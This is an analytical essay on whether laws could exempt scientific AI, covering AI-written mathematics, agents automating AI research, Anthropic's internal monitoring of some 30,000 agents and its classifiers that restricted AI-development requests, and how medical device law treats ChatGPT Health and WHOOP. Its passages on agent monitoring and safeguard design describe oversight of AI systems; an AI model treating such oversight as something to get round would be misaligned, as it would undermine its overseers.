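On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of the company's chatbot.

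OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The model had written many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step, but OpenAI accepts that proofs without such a check may contain mistakes. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times Australia reported that the group had not endorsed them.

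The same model family had a more closely examined success in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it.

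These results fit the argument less well than the enzyme search does. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every one of the 722 papers came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the work may have needed little of the tool use and coordination that biology needs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model. A system might be very good at proving theorems and bad at most office work. OpenAI has not named or released the model, so outsiders can't test how broad it is.

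Different sciences therefore seem to need different mixes of abilities. This helps the case for exempting mathematics alone, but an exemption for "science" would have to admit systems suited to even the most demanding fields.

### AI research as a branch of science

AI researchers form hypotheses, run experiments and submit papers to peer review. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University research centre, defines AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". A law that exempted scientific research without defining the term would probably exempt at least the scientific part of this work.

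The work also follows much the same steps as research in other fields. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation, to sort the company's researchers' use of agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. A genomics laboratory could use the same list with few changes.

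Some of the tests also cross fields. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine, given their code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems went from about 20% success in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later.

A legislator could object that building a large model is mostly engineering. Writing data pipelines and keeping thousands of chips running is not obviously science, and a company preparing a commercial model is developing a product. The objection has some force, and a carefully written exemption might exclude the final training run. It would be harder to exclude the smaller experiments that researchers run beforehand to compare methods and choose which to use in the final run, because those look like science by any ordinary definition.

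### How much AI research agents can do

An exemption that covered AI research would do little harm if AI agents could contribute little to that research. The main evidence on how much they can contribute comes from AI companies.

OpenAI says it reached its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. That figure measures how long the agents ran, not how useful their work was.

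However, OpenAI also found that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

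Anthropic instead uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous work). At AL4, which it calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. No measured area had reached AL5.

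Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings across companies and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The boundary between close direction at AL3 and supervision at AL4 is also a matter of judgement, so another company could report quite a different percentage for similar work.

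METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff over about 11 weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's estimate, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that much of the acceleration came from AI's help with the research.

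METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Readers can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The review is still better evidence than a company's rating of its own work. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies let it use their models for free.

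The clearest test of independent research gave a much less impressive result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built on. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' work.

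The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised most of the colleagues whom Kirgis and his co-authors had asked for predictions. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the study.

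Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result, so a quirk of one model is an unlikely explanation. Both companies have released stronger models since, so the result may already be out of date.

The company figures and this experiment can be reconciled, because agents are good at carrying out well-specified work and poor at choosing questions or recognising a dead end. METR's estimate suggests that companies can speed up AI research considerably by giving agents the well-specified work and leaving those judgements to people. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a fixed score, which agents already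 do well. If most of it consists of improving a fixed score, a science exemption would matter a great deal even with today's agents.

### Naming AI research as an exclusion

The simplest reply is that lawmakers can exempt science but exclude AI research by name. Anthropic has tried something similar as company policy. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it limited the model's help with requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development" (safety document, quoted in Willison 2026). Examples included building the systems that prepare and run the first stage of a model's training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

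At first Anthropic meant to weaken the answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours of the release. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, according to Futurism. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a later article on attempts to test the model, explains that classifiers screened prompts for AI model engineering, cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that a weaker model answered the flagged prompts or the system refused them.

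A developer can therefore treat AI research and biology as different uses of one model, but drawing the boundary is harder. Ready, a software developer, objected that Anthropic gave examples of frontier development but no clear line. He pointed out that ordinary companies now train their own models, and that his small app has one that reorders search results. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* noted that Anthropic's target was narrower than AI research as a whole. A legislator would face the same choice between a broad exclusion that affects small software firms and a narrow one that leaves most AI research unaffected.

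An exclusion that covered only "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, could also move AI research to smaller models, where researchers can develop many of the same methods. A similar shift occurred in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. The computing power its researchers devoted to those models fell by 59.2% the following week, and increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop.

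An exclusion for fully automated AI research would be even weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking "substantial AI R&D acceleration before its full automation". A company could avoid the exclusion by keeping a person in charge of every project and still develop AI much faster.

Anyone writing a rule would also have to decide whether it binds the developer's own staff. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison, argued that if the company with the best model wants a slowdown, it should stop its own organisation from using that model. Anthropic limited what its customers could do, but by August Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's own AI research.

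### Narrow predictors and narrower fields

Another reply is that much useful science doesn't need a general agent. Lawmakers could exempt AlphaFold and other narrow predictors, such as weather models, and science would lose little of what these tools contribute, because people can plan the research around them as they did before agents existed. The restrictions would still slow work like the enzyme search, where Anthropic estimates that the agent saved biologists weeks or months of analysis.

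This is probably the strongest answer to the argument, but it replaces an exemption for science with one for narrow systems, so a system's scientific purpose would matter little. A predictor of delivery times could be just as narrow as a predictor of protein structures, and a legislator worried about superintelligence would have little reason to treat them differently.

Choosing a smaller field helps in a similar way. Medical imaging is far narrower than science. A program that outlines possible tumours on scans can't plan a project or write software, and a regulator could describe its inputs and outputs in a sentence. But general-purpose systems can also be used in a narrow field, so an exemption for "AI used in medical imaging" could cover both the tumour program and Google's MedGemma, which kept its general capabilities.

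### One agent and two tasks

Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to analyse the genome of a newly discovered bacterium and find genes that might make it resistant to antibiotics. The agent reads papers on related species, downloads reference data, writes a program to mark likely genes and runs it on the laboratory's computers. It compares the results with known resistance genes and drafts a report.

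The next day the laboratory asks the same agent to improve a training algorithm, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters as it learns. The agent reads papers on existing algorithms, downloads a small model and some data, changes the code and runs it on the same computers. It compares how quickly the model learns with the original and changed algorithms, then drafts another report. This task requires different subject knowledge but nearly the same skills.

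Whether an exemption admits both tasks depends on its wording. The versions below are illustrations and do not come from any bill.

| Wording of the exemption | Genome analysis | Training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems for scientific research | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems used solely for scientific research | Yes | Yes |
| Use of AI for life-science research | Yes | No, unless the model serves biology |
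| Use of AI for scientific research other than AI research | Yes | No |
| Use of AI for scientific research, except to improve general-purpose models | Yes | Depends on the model |
| AI systems that can only analyse biological sequences | Not with this agent | Not with this agent |

Adding "solely" excludes commercial work such as drafting contracts, but both tasks remain exempt because they are research. The next three wordings can separate the tasks because they apply to each use of the agent. They don't limit its abilities, so someone has to check what the laboratory asks it to do. Only the last wording depends on what the system can do, and it rules out the agent altogether. The laboratory would have to use a narrow gene-finding model and do the planning itself.

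The tasks can also overlap. While analysing the genome, the agent might train a small neural network to find genes, discover that training is slow, and rewrite the training algorithm. A strict exclusion for AI research would forbid this fairly ordinary step in modern biology. An exclusion limited to general-purpose models would allow it, since a gene finder is narrow. But the laboratory could later publish the algorithm and an AI company could use it to train a language model, which would be leakage even if the biologists had not intended it.

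Checking each use would be a large job at an AI company. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time on its main internal platform, and its monitoring system analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. The system screens for dangerous actions and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Sorting the same decisions into biology and AI research would be a different task from detecting danger, and an outside regulator would probably have to rely on the company's own records.

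## How medical device law treats general chatbots

Medical device regulators have long had to decide what a product is for without seeing every use. If a product has a medical purpose, its seller has duties, including proving that it is safe and works as claimed, so the seller of a general chatbot has reason to say it isn't meant for medical use.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, can read a user's medical records and explain test results, but OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. This makes it a good test of how much such a disclaimer counts under medical device law.

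### The test in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. It looks at each software function separately, so a company starts by listing what its product does. Under *Step 1* of the FDA's online guide for software companies, a function may be a device if the company intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The legal definition also covers products that a maker intends to affect the structure or function of the body.

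The company then checks whether an exclusion applies. In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software from the definition, which FDA Law Blog's *FDA Updates the Regulatory Definitions of Certain Software Types* (2021) lists:

- administrative software for health facilities
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease
- electronic medical records
- software that transfers, stores or displays data from medical devices
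- some software that supports clinical decisions

The exclusion for software that displays data does not cover software that interprets or analyses laboratory results, according to the FDA's rule. The exclusion for clinical decision software covers tools for health professionals but not for patients.

A function that meets the definition and fits no exclusion is a device. Its risk class determines how much the company must prove before selling it. The FDA can choose not to enforce the rules against low-risk devices, so a lack of FDA action does not prove that a product is outside the definition.

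Most disputes are about intent. The US regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. An authority can infer their intent from what they say or write, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution.

Under the regulation, a maker's knowledge of how people use its product can also be evidence of intended use, even if the maker neither labels nor advertises the product for that use. But if a device is already lawfully on the market, the FDA will not treat the firm as intending a new use solely because it knows that health care providers use the device that way. This exception protects off-label medicine, in which doctors use approved products for unapproved purposes, but it does not cover a consumer chatbot that has never gone through the FDA's device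 process. The regulation does not specify whether knowledge alone would be enough to make such a chatbot a device.

Some companies and trade groups wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims when deciding a product's intended use. The agency refused in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), because sellers could then avoid regulation by leaving out claims or adding false ones, such as "not for human use". It cited a manufacturer of surgeons' gloves that denied intending them for medical procedures. The manufacturer's only customer, the US government, bought the gloves only for medical use, and the court found that they were devices. The FDA also cited a Minnesota shop that sold synthetic drugs as incense labelled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the sellers, who knew that customers were taking the drugs.

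A device's design can also contradict its label. The FDA gives the example of a stent (a tube that holds a blood vessel or duct open) sized for a different use from the one its maker states. Some companies objected that considering design would discourage products with several uses. The FDA replied that it may leave a software function out of its review if the maker has locked it, but the maker must get any necessary authorisation before unlocking it.

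The FDA's view that intent does not have to come from promotional claims has strong support in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point. In a 2000 tobacco case, four dissenting justices agreed with the FDA, and the majority left the question open.

### The test in the European Union and Britain

EU law relies more on what the manufacturer says. Article 2 of the Medical Device Regulation defines a device as a product, including software, that the manufacturer intends for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. Under the same article, the intended purpose is the one given in the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional and sales materials or statements, and clinical evaluation. The preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a device merely because people use it in healthcare,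 and that lifestyle and well-being software is not a device either.

If software qualifies as a medical device, the manufacturer works out its risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in class IIa or higher, so an independent assessor has to check it before sale.

The EU definition does not mention whether a maker knows how its product is actually used. In *Brain Products v BioSemi* (2012), decided under an earlier directive, a competitor wanted to stop sales of a system for recording brain signals because it had not been certified as a medical device. The maker replied that the system was not for medical use. The EU's Court of Justice held that equipment for investigating the body's processes is a medical device only if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so being capable of medical use is not enough.

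Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use much the same test. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces them, looks for a medical purpose in the labelling, instructions and promotional material. Products that qualify go into classes I, IIa, IIb or III, from lowest to highest risk.

| | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal term | Intended use | Intended purpose | Intended purpose |
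| Maker's labels and promotion | Count | Count | Count |
| Product design | Counts | Not listed in the definition | Not listed in the definition |
| Maker's knowledge of actual use | Can count | Not listed in the definition | Not listed in the definition |

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medical device must assess and reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. A chatbot company that successfully disclaims a medical purpose avoids that duty under device law, even if the misuse is easy to foresee.

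### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI suggested using it to understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan diets and workouts, and compare insurance options. Sample questions included "How's my cholesterol trending?" More than 260 physicians had helped develop it and had given feedback on the models' answers over 600,000 times. Their work shaped how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician.

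OpenAI also wrote that Health was "designed to support, not replace, medical care" and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* describes the product as being for "personal wellness" when explaining why the US health privacy law does not apply to it.

OpenAI knows that people use ChatGPT for health. In January it reported that over 230 million people a week asked about health and wellness. HT World's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* cites another OpenAI figure from the same week, more than 40 million users seeking health advice each day. By July the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). These totals combine requests for recipes with questions about chest pain, so a regulator cannot use them to determine how many people want a diagnosis.

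OpenAI first opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK*, reported that OpenAI had confirmed people in the UK and EU would have to wait while it worked through additional compliance measures. On 23 July, OpenAI launched it for adults in the United States. In late October, OpenAI's January announcement still carried a notice of the US launch that did not mention Europe or Britain.

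The delay does not prove that OpenAI considers Health a device under European law. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* pointed out that EU data protection law also sets strict conditions for processing health data and sending it to the United States, though it added that OpenAI was apparently trying to avoid having Health classified as a medical device. The exclusion covers only the Health feature. iatroX, a company that makes a clinical AI tool, noted that people in Europe can still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms.

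The result of the US test depends on the function. Suggesting a workout probably fits the exclusion for healthy lifestyles. Explaining a blood test fits less easily, because it involves interpreting results and may concern a disease. OpenAI's promotional material includes a testimonial from a user with "multiple overlapping issues", who said that ChatGPT turned his diagnoses, imaging results and surgery notes into a clear timeline. This could be evidence of a medical purpose, although organising records for a conversation with a doctor is not diagnosis.

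A regulator could also cite a statement OpenAI made at the July launch. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, as saying that its latest models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when it is needed. She repeated that ChatGPT was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. US rules count oral statements by a company's representatives as evidence of intent, and deciding who needs emergency care is close to medical triage. OpenAI could reply that it was describing a safety feature. The FDA has accepted a similar point in another setting, saying that extra safety warnings to health care providers about an unapproved use would not count as evidence of intent.

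### Arguments over the disclaimer

The MHRA gave an early view in a 2023 blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*. It said that a language model directed only at general purposes was unlikely to be a medical device if its developer made no medical claims for it, while a model developed, adapted or directed towards medical purposes was likely to be one.

That distinction is difficult to apply to ChatGPT Health. OpenAI says it uses "dedicated training" to improve the models behind health conversations, which sounds like adaptation. But in July those models were GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones, and people also use both for help with programming and essays. If health training is enough to make a model adapted, ordinary ChatGPT may be an adapted model too. Otherwise, a company can make its general model much better at medicine without the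 model counting as adapted.

*Is my software a medical device?*, a guide for software companies by the consultancy Innolitics, presents ChatGPT Health as evidence that "claims, not capability, draw the line". According to the guide, OpenAI has limited its claims carefully enough to keep the product in the general wellness category, and the political environment has probably helped. This explanation fits what has happened so far, but the FDA's decision not to act is weaker evidence than a ruling would be. The agency revised its guidance on wellness and clinical software in January 2026, the same month that OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health.

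The Petrie-Flom Center's May 2026 article *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* takes the opposite position. Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, the two students connected with Harvard Law School who wrote it, argue that the disclaimer cannot settle the matter because all relevant evidence counts under US law. OpenAI knows that people ask for medical advice, and Martin and Peile see a lack of effective safeguards against this as a design choice. Since one medical function can bring a product under FDA authority, they conclude that the agency should treat ChatGPT Health as a device.

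They are right that a disclaimer does not decide the question under US law, but their argument about safeguards is less convincing. The stent in the FDA's example has a feature that suits it to a particular use, whereas a missing restriction leaves a product open to many uses. By their reasoning, a search engine that answers questions about symptoms might also be a device. The health features OpenAI added are better evidence, especially the connection to medical records and the ability to compare a new laboratory result with earlier ones, which search engines normally lack.

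The European lawyers Nordberg, Holmberg and de Heer made a similar case in *When AI Becomes a Health Advisor* (January 2026), writing that ChatGPT Health "plainly falls" within the EU definition of a medical device. They wrote that the disclaimers appeared "strategically positioned" to avoid that status, which could also place the product in the AI Act's high-risk tier. On this view, the product's function for its users matters more than the company's description of it.

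This is harder to establish in the EU than in the United States, because the European definition depends on the manufacturer's intention, and the court in *Brain Products* gave weight to that intention. But the definition also covers promotional statements, and OpenAI's include offers to explain test results. An authority could find a medical purpose in those offers and give the disclaimer little weight, without claiming that function alone decides the matter. The Decoder was more cautious than the Lund University lawyers and wrote that a service for understanding documents and preparing for appointments would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act, unless the EU classified it as medical device software.

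### The UK workshop on intended purpose

On 5 February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on these problems as part of AI Airlock, its programme for testing how device rules apply to medical AI. The participants came from companies, the National Health Service, universities, patient groups and regulators. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports their conclusions, which are not the agency's policy.

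The delegates discussed two products based on language models. One was Nu, a health coach that the digital healthcare provider Numan sells as a wellness tool. Numan planned to add personalised explanations of blood tests. The delegates thought Nu might approach the boundary when it began to interpret an individual's medical data, or when Numan claimed that Nu could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. Explaining blood tests is also one of the main features of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which the workshop did not assess.

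The other product, TORTUS, transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes. Its maker has declared it a class I device. The delegates found it difficult to decide when help with paperwork becomes help with diagnosis. They also worried that doctors might stop checking the notes once they trusted them, weakening the main safeguard against errors.

The delegates felt that a maker's stated intent, or a disclaimer such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice", was not enough if the model told a user definitively that they had a disease. They thought a product's status should depend on what it did and the risks it posed. They also warned makers of non-clinical tools against names such as "Clinical Companion", which can imply a medical purpose.

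Delegates found it harder to say which outputs were medical. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is usually lifestyle advice, but they thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity medication. They saw "You have this disease" as medical and "You may have this disease" as leaving the decision to the user. Under that distinction, a developer could avoid giving medical outputs by training a model to add "may", without making its advice any safer. The MHRA's own summary of the rules is stricter on a related point. An indicative diagnosis from a device for members of the public may be enough to count as direct diagnosis, which affects the device's risk class.

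The delegates suggested that makers of non-medical products that come close to the definition of a medical device publish a "Disqualification Statement" explaining why the product is not a device and how they stop its functions from expanding. The MHRA could not enforce these statements, because its medical device powers don't cover products outside the definition. Still, the statements would give outsiders a specific claim to test, unlike a general disclaimer.

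### Whether general models give medical advice

Researchers can test a model's output even if lawyers disagree about what its maker intends. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) studied GPT-4 and Llama-3, two general models that the FDA had not authorised for clinical decisions. The researchers gave the models the FDA's criteria for decision support that does not count as a device, then presented scenarios involving preventive care and medical emergencies. Both models readily produced device-like advice in a range of them. This suggests that instructions alone do not reliably stop a general model from giving such advice, although both models are now old.

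In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published an independent test of ChatGPT Health, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 patient scenarios from 21 areas of medicine and presented each under 16 conditions, changing details such as whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. They compared the 960 resulting answers with physicians' judgements of how quickly each patient needed care.

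ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. Techlusive's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Health with Apple Health and medical records integration* (2026) carries a headline describing this as missed emergency care in over half of cases. The system recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to hospital immediately.

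The 52% figure is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim of more than 99%. OpenAI's figure was for newer models on its own evaluations, while the researchers tested an early version on scenarios they had written to be difficult as well as typical. Better models and the choice of cases may each explain much of the gap. Neither figure measures how often real patients receive bad advice, because they leave out details, ask further questions and sometimes ignore the answer.

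Whether a chatbot counts as a medical device depends less on the accuracy of its advice than on the kind of advice it gives. A chatbot that tells someone with particular symptoms to wait two days is doing a form of triage, even if the advice is wrong. Its maker can still argue that users are misusing it, and in the EU that argument has some force as long as the maker does not invite questions about symptoms in its promotional material.

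Companies can also build openly medical products on the same models. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app with an estimated five million downloads, used GPT-4 to run AI Doctor, a chatbot with characters presented as medical specialists. In one test, a user reported chest pain and shortness of breath after a long flight. The chatbot suggested jet lag and recommended rest and light exercise, although these symptoms can indicate a blood clot in the lungs. The app had no approval as a medical device in the EU or the United States. Its claims made it fairly clear that medical device law applied, but regulators still had to enforce it.

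### One model with countless uses

The intended-purpose test works best when a product has few plausible uses. The gloves in the American case had one customer and one use, so their real purpose was easy to infer. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who want different things. If 1% of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week wanted a diagnosis, that would be three million people. A regulator would have to decide whether a small share of use that involves so many people shows what the maker intends.

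A chatbot's functions are also difficult to separate. Suppose a user asks why they are always tired. The model might recommend more sleep, which is wellness advice. If it has the user's blood test results, it might say that their iron is low or that they are anaemic. The workshop delegates could not tell from the existing rules whether either statement would count as direct diagnosis. All three answers come from the same model and text box, and the company cannot list every possible answer in advance.

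OpenAI's redesign in July made the functions harder to separate. In the early trial, people with access to the dedicated Health space held more than 70% of their health conversations outside it. OpenAI therefore let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission. ChatGPT can now consider a dietary restriction when suggesting a restaurant, or a recent injury when planning a weekend. As a result, a regulator can no longer treat the Health space as a separate product.

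The test may even put careful companies at a disadvantage. The workshop delegates wanted makers of medical AI to put technical limits on what their products will answer, but recognised that users might then turn to general models without those limits. They proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That would protect patients from some bad answers, but it would also remove help that many people find useful, including some who cannot easily see a doctor.

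There is a good case for keeping the test. To check whether a device works, an assessor needs to know which patients it is for, which condition it addresses and what a correct result looks like. A general chatbot has no complete list of these. If every product capable of medical use were a device, regulators might have to assess search engines, spreadsheets and textbooks, and would have less time for products that people rely on for treatment. Authorities can also hold a company to its stated purpose after launch.

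Defenders can add that other laws still apply to a product outside device law. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026) describes a lawsuit that Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, filed against OpenAI in July. He alleges that GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model he used, dismissed his symptoms and led him to delay treatment for about six weeks, until a blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. His claims include negligence and practising medicine without a licence, and he wants the court to halt Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify its safety. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care.

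A lawsuit can compensate someone after an injury, but device law is meant to prevent the injury by requiring evidence before sale. The conversations in Winters' complaint took place in ordinary ChatGPT, months before OpenAI launched a health product, so treating only the Health feature as a device would not have covered them. They would have been covered if all of ChatGPT were treated as a device, but the FDA would then have to decide what evidence could show that a general chatbot is safe for every medical question a user might ask.

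## How regulators moved the medical boundary in 2025 and 2026

The FDA also has some freedom to decide where medical device law begins, and in January 2026 it moved that boundary in two places without Congress changing the law. It let more products count as "general wellness" products, which help people stay healthy without treating disease. It also stopped enforcing its rules against some clinical decision support software, which gives doctors information or recommendations about a patient.

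The wellness change followed a dispute with WHOOP, which makes screenless fitness bands. The dispute was over whether a company can avoid device law by describing a health feature as wellness, a question that also applies to chatbots.

### WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In 2025 WHOOP introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* explains that the wearer first calibrates the band with an ordinary blood pressure cuff. The software then estimates blood pressure from heart rate, variation in heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep. WHOOP said it trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and checked the results against clinical readings.

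WHOOP sold the feature without FDA authorisation. The company met FDA officials twice in May 2025 and wrote to them in June, arguing that the feature was not a device because WHOOP did not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. WHOOP also relied on the legal exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software.

The FDA rejected both arguments on 14 July. Its *Warning Letter* (2025) states that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with the diagnosis of high and low blood pressure. On this view, a company that offers such an estimate intends a medical use even if it never mentions a disease. The FDA added that it had already cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices although their labels did not mention diagnosis.

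The FDA also used WHOOP's words and design as evidence. WHOOP's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights", and the feature displayed readings on a green, yellow and orange gauge with a target range. The FDA said WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and the agency had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor high blood pressure.

Even if WHOOP had intended the feature only for wellness, the FDA considered it too risky for the agency's wellness policy. A falsely low estimate could reassure someone who has high blood pressure. If a doctor then measured a high value, the doctor might attribute it to white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure caused by nerves at the clinic. The patient could go without treatment and later have a stroke or heart failure.

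The FDA warned WHOOP that it could seize products, seek an injunction or impose fines. WHOOP still refused to disable its blood pressure feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025).

Some lawyers thought the FDA had gone too far. FDA Law Blog's *Blood Pressure Rising* objected that device status had long depended on a seller's claims, while the FDA now relied almost entirely on a measurement's "inherent" link to a disease. The objection has some merit, because heart rate can also help with a diagnosis. The same reasoning might therefore turn every fitness watch into a medical device. But US rules on intended use also cover a product's design, and "medical-grade" was WHOOP's own claim. The FDA could probably have made a narrower case from those two facts.

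### The new wellness policy

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2019 wellness policy. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), estimates of blood pressure, blood glucose, oxygen saturation and heart rate variability can be wellness features if the company intends them solely for wellness. There are six conditions. The product must:

- be non-invasive and not implanted
- avoid any technology that could endanger people without specific regulatory controls
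- not be for diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease
- not be a substitute for a device that the FDA has authorised
- not prompt or guide specific clinical action or medical management
- not show values that mimic clinical ones, unless tests by the manufacturer or published research, for example, have validated them

One of the FDA's examples closely resembles WHOOP's product. The example is a wristband that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor and also reports sleep and pulse rate. The FDA counts it as a low-risk wellness product if the blood pressure values are validated and none of the company's claims imply a medical use.

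Companies also may not refer to diagnostic thresholds or claim clinical accuracy. Calling a product "medical grade" rules it out, so WHOOP's original website would still have caused the company problems. The product may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found these limits hard to reconcile. A company may show validated clinical values but not the thresholds that give those values clinical meaning. The lawyers also wrote that users will be confused if they are told to seek medical advice but not why.

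In another apparent contradiction, the policy ruled out references to specific diseases but elsewhere accepted claims that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure. The FDA officials Roberts and Deoras (2026) treated such lifestyle claims as an exception in *Refresh on General Wellness*, a public presentation in February.

The FDA had also shifted its focus on risk. In the warning letter, it worried that a wrong number could delay treatment, but in the new policy it focuses on physical harm from the technology. A glucose monitor with tiny needles does not count as low-risk, even if the company sells it only to help people understand their diet, because it pierces the skin. An optical sensor that made the same estimate could qualify as low-risk. The validation condition reduces the danger of wrong numbers, but manufacturers can do the testing themselves, and the FDA does not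 plan to review it before sale.

WHOOP modified its feature after the warning letter. MedTech Dive reported that the changes included new boundaries on the dial, so that users would not think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), Angela Krueger, who had signed the warning letter, said the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements for the modified feature. She cited WHOOP's changes and the new policy.

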